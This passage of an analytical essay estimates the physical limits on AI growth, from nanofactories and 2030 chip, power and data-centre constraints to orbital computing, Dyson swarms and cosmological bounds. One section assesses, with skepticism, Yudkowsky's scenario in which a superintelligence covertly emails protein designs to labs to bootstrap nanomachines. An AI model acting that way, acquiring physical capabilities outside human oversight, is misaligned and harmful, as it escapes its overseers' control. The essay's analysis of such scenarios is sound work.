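Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis, then programmable assembly, then many devices working in parallel, all by 2023. It expected commercial nanofactories by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 investigation by a computational physicist, found the project far behind schedule. Every publication on the group's list appeared to be theoretical or computational. The group also had much less money than it wanted, so the missed dates are only weak evidence that the machines are impossible. A reader of the investigation reported that two or three private companies were pursuing the technology, and their work may not be public. On the published evidence up to 2023, a few positioning operations had reached grade 3, while the nanofactory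 and its computer remained at grade 2.

### Whether a superintelligent designer could shorten the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that a superintelligence could quickly develop diamond-like nanomachines. In a scenario quoted in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the superintelligence works out how proteins fold and emails its designs to laboratories that make proteins to order. The proteins form a simple molecular assembler, which builds better machines, and after a few more stages these build the diamond-like ones.

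The argument for this is that much of the missing work is design. Someone has to choose among an enormous number of molecules, tools and routes, and few people have tried. A superintelligence could compare many more options, invent better simulation methods and design each stage to work despite remaining unknowns. The field's slow progress is weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence would work, because the field is small and underfunded.

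The opposing argument is that reasoning alone can't replace missing measurements. Jones's questions about friction, surfaces and reactions have definite answers, but nobody has measured most of them. A simulation can replace a measurement only where its approximations hold, and checking whether they hold for an unfamiliar surface takes an experiment. Even predicting how proteins fold, the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario, took measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts many protein structures well, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

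Drexler's method adds to the difficulty. He acknowledges that the stiff structures he can model most reliably will be among the hardest to make. The flexible molecules chemists can make today are much harder to model. A designer could therefore design much of the final machine by calculation, but would need laboratory experiments most at the beginning, when the laboratory's tools are worst.

A superintelligence would probably need fewer experiments than people do, since it could choose more informative ones. The time saved depends on the number of rounds of experiments and the length of each. If ordering and testing a new set of molecules takes two weeks, 50 rounds take almost two years and 10 rounds take about five months. Yudkowsky's scenario requires very few rounds, and no design calculation has shown that so few would be enough.

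## Checking power, chips and construction time on Earth

Unless someone soon builds a machine like Drexler's nanofactory, AI will keep running on chips from ordinary factories and electricity from ordinary power stations. A forecast for the next ten years therefore shouldn't assume more chips or electricity than these can supply.

### A worked example for 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Suppose a company wants to finish such a run in 100 days on NVIDIA's Rubin chips, each of which performs up to 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit FLOP a second. The table assumes that the chips average 30% of this peak, which is similar to the fraction of the H100's 8-bit peak that xAI got when it trained Grok 4.

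| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8.64 million seconds | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| Chips | 5.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each | 4.4 million |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes a chip | 1.3 billion gigabytes |
| Power | 2,500 watts a chip | 11 gigawatts |
| Energy | 11 gigawatts for 100 days | 26 terawatt-hours |
| Money | $100,000 a chip | $440 billion |

The price comes from an Epoch AI projection quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025). The projected supercomputer has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and draws 9 gigawatts. Scaling the cost by power instead of by the number of chips gives $22 billion per gigawatt, or about $245 billion for the example.

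The power needed is also uncertain. NVIDIA's data-centre design allows 2,500 watts for each Rubin chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, a factor based on the previous generation's racks. For Rubin, that gives 4,500 to 5,750 watts per chip, or 20 to 25 gigawatts in total. However, chips designed closer to 2030 might need only half as much power for the same work.

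The last quantity to check is construction time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt. To have 11 gigawatts ready in January 2030, the company could split the work among eleven one-gigawatt sites. It would have to start them by January 2029 if they were built as fast as the fastest site, or by the middle of 2026 if they were as slow as the slowest.

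### Supply in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, chipmakers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, while the run in the example needs 39 million.

Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That average includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* has total capacity growing 2.6 times in a year. Over four years, capacity would multiply by 119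 if it grew 3.3 times a year, or by 39 if it grew 2.5 times a year. The example would then need about 2% or 7% of the world's AI chips, respectively, so total chip supply would not rule it out.

It would be much harder to put the chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene has 824. Epoch expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It calculates that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

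The five largest planned sites would have 9.1 gigawatts for computing equipment by 2028. If cooling adds 20% to the equipment's power use, the example's 11-gigawatt supply leaves 9.2 gigawatts for the equipment, enough to fill all five sites. Rival companies are building those sites, but more could be ready by 2030, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that companies have gone from empty land to an operating site in under two years.

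Sites also fall behind schedule. In 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt of total power by July 2026. In November, the Microsoft and Meta sites among them still ranked below Abilene, which implies that each had less than about 990 megawatts, including cooling. Both probably missed their dates, but the estimates are too rough for us to be certain.

Individual companies have grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing fleet tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the tripling continued, the fleet would pass 11 gigawatts in 2027 and 25 gigawatts in 2028.

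### Which shortage comes first

Memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, according to a March 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the parts together. Manufacturers could make enough processors but not enough memory or packaging. The example needs as much high-bandwidth memory as 16 million H100s contain.

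Finished chips also need electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes developers turning to their own gas-fired generators because grid connections take so long. Satellite tracking shows that many of these projects are still at an early stage. One difficulty is that an AI data centre's power demand swings quickly and widely. Data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors have also grown, from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts, but they will supply no power until the reactors are built.

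Tech Jack Solutions' *AI's Energy Bill Is Coming Due* reports that developers have announced 11 gigawatts of data centres without starting construction, and attributes this to the grid rather than a lack of capital. This is weak evidence because the figure comes third-hand from the research company Sightline Climate. The figure also doesn't show how many projects developers have cancelled.

Analysts disagree about which shortage matters most. In April 2025 Epoch AI thought companies could probably get enough chips and capital but might run short of power by 2030. In August 2026 it cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building even faster would require dramatic economic changes. *The Economics of Recursive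 Self-Improvement* lists power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on future computing.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Memory and packaging limited how many chips companies could buy in 2025, and grid connections limit where and when companies can switch those chips on. Money becomes a tighter limit towards 2030. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, spending has to grow by two-thirds a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach $7.7 trillion after four years, or more than 6% of the world's present economic output. Investors might fund that if AI earned enough, but the large cloud companies were already close to spending more than their operations brought in, and in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that they would do so in the third quarter.

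### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Epoch AI studied four constraints on growth to 2030: power, chip manufacturing, data, and the latency of training. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI considered power and chips the most serious. Later shortages of memory, packaging and grid connections support that judgement.

Training compute has also continued to grow fourfold a year, as far as anyone can check. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4's at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that month. The same trend gives 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026 and 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029, but nobody has published the estimates needed to check the 2026 figure.

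The study projected that by 2030 a single site would provide 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run, and a network of distant sites would provide 2 to 45. New Carlisle reached the bottom of the single-site range in 2026. The run in the example would need 11 to 25 gigawatts, more than any single site was projected to provide, so the company would have to divide it among regions.

### Five orders of magnitude from energy on Earth

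After 2030, growth depends on how much energy people can collect. Davidson and colleagues get their 5 OOMs for chip production on Earth by multiplying two increases. AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and solar power raises the energy people capture 3,000-fold. The product is 300,000, or 5.5 OOMs, which they round down.

AI has already used up part of the hundredfold increase. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, so its use could grow by a factor of 20 to 60 before reaching 10–30% of today's supply. If computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, AI's power use would nearly double each year and reach that range in the early 2030s. Further growth at that pace would require a much larger electricity supply.

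The 3,000-fold increase is much harder to achieve. People use energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is about 57,000 terawatts, almost half of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. All the land on Earth receives only about 28,000 terawatts, so even perfect solar panels covering every continent would supply only about half the power needed.

The table shows how much power land could provide with real solar panels, assuming they convert 22% of sunlight to electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* gives the IEA's estimate that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. On Ritchie's figures, about a third of that went to AI, an average of 18 gigawatts.

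| Land covered with panels | Electricity (terawatts) | AI's share at 10–30% (terawatts) | Growth in AI's power since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 6–18 | 2.5–3 OOMs |
| 10% | 600 | 60–180 | 3.5–4 OOMs |
| 100% | 6,000 | 600–1,800 | 4.5–5 OOMs |

Five OOMs of growth would therefore mean covering all the land on Earth and giving AI 30% of the electricity. Covering a tenth of the land, an area somewhat smaller than Russia, would allow 3.5 to 4 OOMs. That is still an enormous increase, but anyone who forecasts the full five has to explain where people would live and grow food.

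### Waste heat

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Solar power adds little heat overall, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, though dark panels on bright desert do add some. Nuclear and fossil fuels add new heat, as would solar power beamed down from space.

The Earth's temperature settles where it radiates as much heat as it takes in. The heat it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. If it absorbs sunlight at a rate S and people add heat at a rate P, the temperature rises by a factor of (1 + P/S)^(1/4). For small amounts of added heat, the rise is

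ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (P/S)

With an average surface temperature of 288 K and S at 120,000 terawatts, the warming is 72 °C × P/S. Warming the Earth by 1 °C takes about 1,700 terawatts, 90 times the world's present energy use. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. These could double or triple the warming and lower the limit for 1 °C to between 550 and 850 terawatts.

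If AI took 10–30% of that non-solar power, AI's power supply could grow by about 3.5 to 4.4 orders of magnitude before the total caused 1 °C of warming. Supplying the full 3,000-fold increase in energy with nuclear fusion would warm the Earth by about 29 °C, even without feedbacks. Waste heat therefore rules out using non-solar power on Earth for the largest forecasts, but it is irrelevant to the 2030 example, since even 25 gigawatts would warm the planet by about 0.00002 °C.

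### Factories that build more factories

Growth of several orders of magnitude would take a very long time at the usual pace of construction. Forethought proposes to solve this with its chip production loop, in which robots would also build more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, so the industry would grow exponentially. If the robots also improved their own design, the growth rate would rise. On this basis, Forethought estimates a chance of about 80% that chip production alone could sustain accelerating progress.

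The argument does not at first account for resource limits, and the probability excludes regulation and conflict. Forethought acknowledges that scarce materials could take more and more work to extract, but replies that innovation has more than offset this in the past.

The doubling argument doesn't include a doubling time. Forethought uses about 12 months as a rough figure for AI chips, based on the growth of NVIDIA's revenue. But that growth relied on the rest of the economy for workers, money and equipment, which a self-expanding industry would have to replace. Drexler's figure of less than three hours comes from the calculated speed of a nanofactory that nobody has built.

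A simple equation shows what the doubling time depends on:

g = p·e^(−gL) − d

Here g is the growth rate, and p is the amount of new equipment that existing equipment can make in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. L is the construction delay in years, and d is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. The exponential appears because builders started today's new equipment L years ago, when the industry was smaller. The doubling time is (ln 2)/g.

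Suppose the industry can build a copy of itself in a year, so p = 1. With no delay or wear, it doubles every 8 months. If a fifth of the machines wear out each year (d = 0.2), doubling takes 10 months. Adding a two-year construction delay, which is plausible for a chip factory, raises the doubling time to just over two years. Growing by five OOMs takes about 17 doublings, or 12 years with no delay or wear and 36 years with both. If p is no greater than d, machines wear out at least as fast as the industry can replace them, so it doesn't grow.

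Chip wear matters less when computing capacity grows quickly. Epoch AI notes that people disagree about how long AI chips last. When capacity grows 2.5 times a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of the total, so retiring them barely reduces it. If capacity grew 20% a year, they would make up almost half.

Supply chains are a more serious objection because p has to cover everything the industry uses, including its mines, chemical plants and machine tools. Suppose robots could double production of everything each year except one machine for printing circuits, whose production grew by 20%. Once the spare machines were in use, chip production would also grow by about 20% a year. Robots might learn to make the scarce machine, or engineers might design chips that don't need it. But the memory shortage of 2025 shows that a single component can hold back a whole industry.

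### Burtsev's model of physical headroom

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) separates what AI software could do from what the available hardware can run. He first models how AI capability would grow if hardware were no constraint, then marks two illustrative levels of capability, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, and a higher one for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

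Running an AI at either level takes a certain amount of computing capacity. Physical headroom, F, is the capacity available when the software reaches AGI divided by the capacity AGI needs. If F is below 1, the software exists but nobody can run it at the required scale. Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much capacity as AGI and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25, or 28% a year. There is then enough capacity for ASI after

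t = ln(100/F) / 0.25

years, counting from the date the software reaches AGI. In the scenario he uses, the software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. His assumptions imply these delays:

| Physical headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

Burtsev presents these values as illustrations rather than forecasts, and capacity has recently grown much faster than 28% a year. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take about five years, and none of the three cases would delay ASI.

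Headroom matters much more if software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to ASI in about five months. With a headroom of 2, building enough capacity would take more than four years, even if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. A software explosion could therefore produce designs for a superintelligence years before anyone could run it. This assumes that ASI needs 100 times the capacity AGI does. If better algorithms cut that to twice the capacity, the existing hardware would be enough.

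## Checking computation in space and on the scale of stars

Energy collected on Earth could raise AI's power supply by at most about five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues estimate that moving the collectors into space could add another nine orders of magnitude. As a first step, companies have begun testing computers in low Earth orbit, where sunlight is plentiful but heat is hard to get rid of.

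### Cooling a computer in a vacuum

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from chips. A computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area, T is the absolute temperature, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity ε is 1 for a perfect radiator and lower for real ones. At 300 K a perfect surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it takes about 1.1 square kilometres of panel to radiate one gigawatt. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) cites 13,000 square feet per megawatt, or 1.2 square kilometres per gigawatt, which matches the formula with an emissivity of 0.9.

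Sunlight near the Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so a radiator panel that faced the Sun and absorbed a tenth of the light would lose about 15% of its cooling capacity. Designers avoid most of this loss by turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun. A side that faces the Earth also absorbs up to about 190 watts per square metre of infrared from the planet.

The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a panel at 350 K sheds almost twice as much as one at 300 K. However, the chips then have to run hotter than the panel.

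The solar panels need more area than the radiators. Generating one gigawatt takes 3.7 square kilometres of panels if cells cover 90% of their surface and convert 22% of the light. Heat therefore doesn't rule out large computers in orbit, but radiators add weight, which raises launch costs.

### Google's Suncatcher

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's plan, Project Suncatcher. Its example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, at an altitude of 650 kilometres. The cluster's orbit follows the line between day and night, so its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Each satellite would carry Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and exchange data with its neighbours by laser.

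The satellites fly 100 to 200 metres apart because a laser beam spreads out, and beyond a certain distance the power received falls with the square of the distance. Google wants each link to carry about 10 terabits a second. Commercial links between satellites carry 0.001 to 0.1, and a laboratory test reached 0.8 in each direction. Even 10 terabits is only 1.25 terabytes a second for a whole satellite, about a third of what a single Rubin chip can exchange with others in its rack. Such a cluster would be much better suited to running trained models than to training large ones.

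Radiation is also less of a problem for running models than for training them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google fired protons at a TPU and found no permanent failures attributable to the accumulated dose, even at 20 times the dose expected in five years. But the protons also caused silent errors, which are bit flips that trigger no warning, at a rate that implies about nine per chip per year in orbit. For a chip answering one query a second, that is one error in roughly three million answers. A training run on 100,000 chips would have one about every 36 seconds, and the researchers leave open how much damage this would do.

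*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a different layout that joins solar panels, computers and radiators in one long structure. The computers sit half a metre apart, so copper wires can replace the lasers.

The cost of Google's plan depends mainly on the price of a launch. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. At that rate, the price would fall from $1,800 per kilogram after 400 tonnes to $200 after about 370,000 tonnes, nearly ten doublings later. Launching that much would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, or 180 a year until about 2035. At $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about $810 per year of a satellite's life, within the range of $570 to $3,000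 that American data centres pay for a kilowatt-year of electricity.

This comparison favours space because it uses the weight of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, which carry no racks of AI chips, and leaves out the cost of building the satellites. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current launch prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram.

Google launched a refrigerator-sized prototype satellite with four TPUs on 1 October 2026. Mediasat's *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit* (2026) reports that heat limits the chips to 15-minute sessions and that the radiators are among the heaviest parts. The solar arrays supply about one kilowatt, which a radiator of little more than a square metre could shed at 300 K, so the short sessions reflect the small size of the test satellite rather than a physical limit. By the end of October, Google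 had received a response from the satellite, which Beals (2026) calls the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The start-up Starcloud had already run a model on an NVIDIA H100 in space in 2025. Google plans to test the laser links with two more satellites in 2027.

### SpaceX's million satellites

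SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, is far larger. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed up to one million computing satellites. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) puts the average power of each satellite's computers at 175 kilowatts. One million satellites would therefore use 175 gigawatts, roughly ten times AI's average power use in 2025.

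The published design gives enough detail to check the cooling. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite has 110 square metres of two-sided radiator. Perfect panels of that size would have to run at 71 °C to shed 175 kilowatts, and at 103 °C to shed the peak load of 250 kilowatts. On the ground, NVIDIA cools its Rubin equipment with water at 45 °C, but at that temperature the radiators would shed only 128 kilowatts. SpaceX would need a much hotter coolant, heat pumps or larger radiators.

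*The heart of Starmind* describes a space version of NVIDIA's rack with 72 Rubin chips, which would draw 130 to 166 kilowatts. That matches the power supply fairly well.

Launching a million satellites is much harder than cooling one. SpaceX hasn't published the satellites' mass, but if they weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power, as Starlink's do, a 250-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 5 tonnes. A Starship carrying 200 tonnes could lift 39 of them, so launching the constellation would take about 26,000 flights. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants 30 flights a day by 2030. The company's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, all on its older Falcon 9. If the satellites lasted five years, as Starlink's do, replacing them would take 14 flights a day indefinitely.

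At $200 per kilogram, launching this mass would add about $6 billion to the cost of each gigawatt. At $3,600 per kilogram, the Falcon 9 price that Google's researchers used, it would add $105 billion, almost five times the projected cost of a gigawatt on the ground, including chips. Starmind therefore makes economic sense only if Starship launches become cheap and routine. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that Starship's two latest test flights each put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit.

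SpaceX intends to launch the first Starmind satellite in the second half of 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), the licence requires one working satellite by 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. The FCC's approval is weak evidence that SpaceX can meet these deadlines, since the agency declined to judge whether the plan was commercially viable.

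### From orbit to a Dyson swarm

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the orbits they favour to have room for terawatts of computing. One terawatt is about 55 times AI's average power use in 2025, an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Much more power would require collectors that orbit the Sun instead of the Earth.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a growing civilisation might eventually capture most of its star's light. A solid shell around a star would be unstable, so most later designs use a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors in orbit. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Davidson and colleagues multiply their limit for energy collected on Earth by a billion, which gives 5.7 × 10²⁵ watts. This is 15% of the Sun's output, so their estimate allows for losses. By comparison, Starmind's solar panels would catch about three parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's light.

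A swarm could perform 6 × 10³⁸ 8-bit FLOP a second without exotic chips, using panels that convert 22% of the light and hardware as efficient as NVIDIA's Rubin data centre. That is equivalent to a trillion Grok 4 training runs every second. At the Landauer limit, the Sun's full output could power 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at 300 K.

Collectors in random orbits around a star shade one another, so capturing the last of its light takes a lot of extra collector area. If their total area is x times that of a sphere around the star at the same distance, they catch a fraction 1 − e⁻ˣ of the light. An area equal to the sphere's catches 63%, and three times that area catches 95%.

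### What colder computers gain

A colder computer can erase more bits per joule, but it needs larger radiators. All the light a swarm absorbs has to leave again as heat, so for a complete shell of radius R around a star of power L,

4πR²σT⁴ = L

Halving the temperature therefore takes 16 times the area. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the greatest number of bits such a shell could erase each second:

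r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

T* is the star's surface temperature, about 5,770 K for the Sun. The last bracket is the share of the light's energy that an ideal engine could turn into work. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into surroundings at the same temperature.

The table applies these formulas to the Sun, for shells that radiate only outwards and weigh one kilogram per square metre. Distances are in astronomical units (au), the average distance from the Earth to the Sun.

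| Temperature | Radius (au) | Bit erasures a second | Mass | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K | 1.0 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.8 Mercurys | 17 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.5 Mercurys | 28 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 11 Earths | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 170 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 4.4 Jupiters | 2 days |
| 10 K | 1,540 | 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ | A third of the Sun | 18 days |

Cooling the shell from 300 K to 10 K multiplies its computation by 32 and its mass by 810,000. The planets together have only enough mass for a shell as cold as about 40 K, and most of that mass is hydrogen and helium. Wright calculates that doubling the mass of a large shell increases its computation by only about 20%, so he expects builders to prefer small, hot shells. A builder with too little material to catch most of the light should put that material as close to the star as the machinery can stand.

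The light delay limits what a swarm could do as a single machine. If each step of a calculation needed a message from one side of the Earth's orbit to the other, the swarm could complete only about 7,900 steps in three months, compared with 2.2 billion in the largest training run that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered possible. As with a Jupiter brain, the distant parts of a swarm would have to work separately.

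A swarm would also need constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (2025) examines how planets pull members of a swarm out of their orbits, and how collisions can then set off a cascade as fragments hit other members. Builders could remove the planets. Taking the Earth apart would use a few days of the Sun's total output, and ejecting Jupiter from the solar system would use decades of it.

### Whether nested shells help

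Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka brain is a set of Dyson swarms nested like Russian dolls. The innermost computers run hot on direct sunlight, and each layer further out runs on waste heat from the layer inside it. Intuitively, reusing the heat should allow more computation.

Wright finds that adding an inner shell doesn't increase total computation at the Landauer limit. Suppose an inner shell at temperature T₁ passes its heat to an outer one at T₂. Apart from a common factor, the inner shell erases 1/T₁ − 1/T* bits a second and the outer one erases 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. When the two are added, T₁ cancels and leaves 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which the outer shell could have erased alone. The total depends on how much entropy the light gains between leaving the star and leaving the last shell, and intermediate shells don't change that. With less than ideal engines, an inner shell lowers the total.

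The argument fails for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, such as today's, because their energy use per operation depends little on temperature. These computers benefit from using the same energy several times. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could extract 3.6 times the star's output in useful work, while a single shell can extract at most the star's output. To get this modest gain, builders would need chips that work at 1,000 K and an outermost shell that, at one kilogram per square metre, would have a third of the Sun's mass.

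### Taking Mercury apart

A swarm needs a planet's worth of material, and Mercury is the usual candidate because it is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a plan to build a swarm from Mercury and use the energy it collects to launch self-copying probes to other galaxies. They calculate that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

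Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, a figure that IFLScience repeats. The Sun emits that much energy in 79 minutes, but the builders would have almost none of it at the start. The plan relies on turning the first material into solar collectors, whose power helps to remove more material for more collectors. *Intergalactic colonization and the Fermi Paradox* (2015), a forum thread, gives the total time as 31 years, with most of the work done in the last year.

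Online discussions sometimes describe the plan as assuming a five-year doubling time. That can't be right, because 31 years would contain only six doublings, enough for a 74-fold increase. The schedule makes more sense if five years is the time for one round of digging, manufacture and launch. A rough calculation shows why growth could be so fast:

- Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers 9,100 watts per square metre. If collectors convert a third of it and a tenth of that power goes into launches, each square metre supplies 300 watts for launching.
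- Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 4 kilograms per square metre. If the other half is waste, each new square metre requires launching 8 kilograms.
- Escaping Mercury's gravity takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, or 72 megajoules in all. One square metre of collector supplies that in under three days.

In five years, each square metre could therefore launch the material for about 650 more. Starting with one square kilometre, the swarm would surround the Sun after just under six rounds, or 30 years. It would take about 8 years with one-year rounds and more than 50 with ten-year rounds. The total time depends almost entirely on how fast the factories work and very little on energy.

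That is also the least certain part. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including self-reproduction, and to automate any task. They expect this "over the next few millennia", so their 31 years begin only once the technology exists. On the earlier scale for unbuilt machines, a self-copying factory for Mercury rates grade 2 at best. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Freitas for a self-copying probe that would take 500 years to make one copy, largely because it gathers fuel slowly.

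Heat is another weak point. Removing most of the planet in a year takes 5.7 × 10²² watts. If just 1% of that turned into heat at Mercury's surface and had to radiate away, the surface would reach about 3,400 K, far above the melting point of iron. The launched rock could carry away some of the heat, but rock heated by 700 degrees holds only about a tenth of the energy needed to launch it. The launchers would therefore have to be very efficient, and most of the smelting would have to happen in orbit.

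Other assumptions give much slower growth. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models collectors built on Mars. If the builders use 30% of the swarm's power for further construction, exponential growth begins only after 115 years. If they use 99%, the swarm takes about 45 years to supply the Earth with 10 to 100 terawatts. The upper figure is about five times the world's present energy use.

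### How much the universe could compute

Seth Lloyd's *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) applies the reasoning behind his one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" to the whole universe. Lloyd took the maximum Margolus–Levitin rate for all the energy within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang and multiplied it by the universe's age. He found that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations, on about 10⁹⁰ bits if gravity stores no information.

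Lloyd's total covers the past. Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of future thought. He assumed that a creature's rate of thought and the energy it uses per thought are both proportional to its temperature T, so its power use is proportional to T². If its temperature falls over time t as t^(−3/4), its total thought is proportional to the integral of t^(−3/4), which grows without limit, but its total energy use is proportional to the integral of t^(−3/2), which is finite.

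Dyson calculated that the waste heat a creature can radiate falls as T³, faster than the power it uses, so a cold enough creature would overheat. His solution was for the creature to hibernate, spending an ever larger share of its time asleep while continuing to radiate. If the share of time awake is proportional to T, total thought depends on the integral of T² over time and total energy on the integral of T³. A creature whose temperature falls as t^(−2/5) could therefore still have infinite thought using finite energy.

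Dyson's argument requires the temperature to keep falling for ever. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and a universe that keeps accelerating has a lowest temperature, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, and this figure never gets any smaller. Acceleration also carries distant matter permanently out of reach. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that a civilisation could collect at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough for 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures at the lowest temperature. Thought could then continue for ever only if it erased nothing, but every real computer has to erase bits to correct its errors.

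### Waiting for a colder universe

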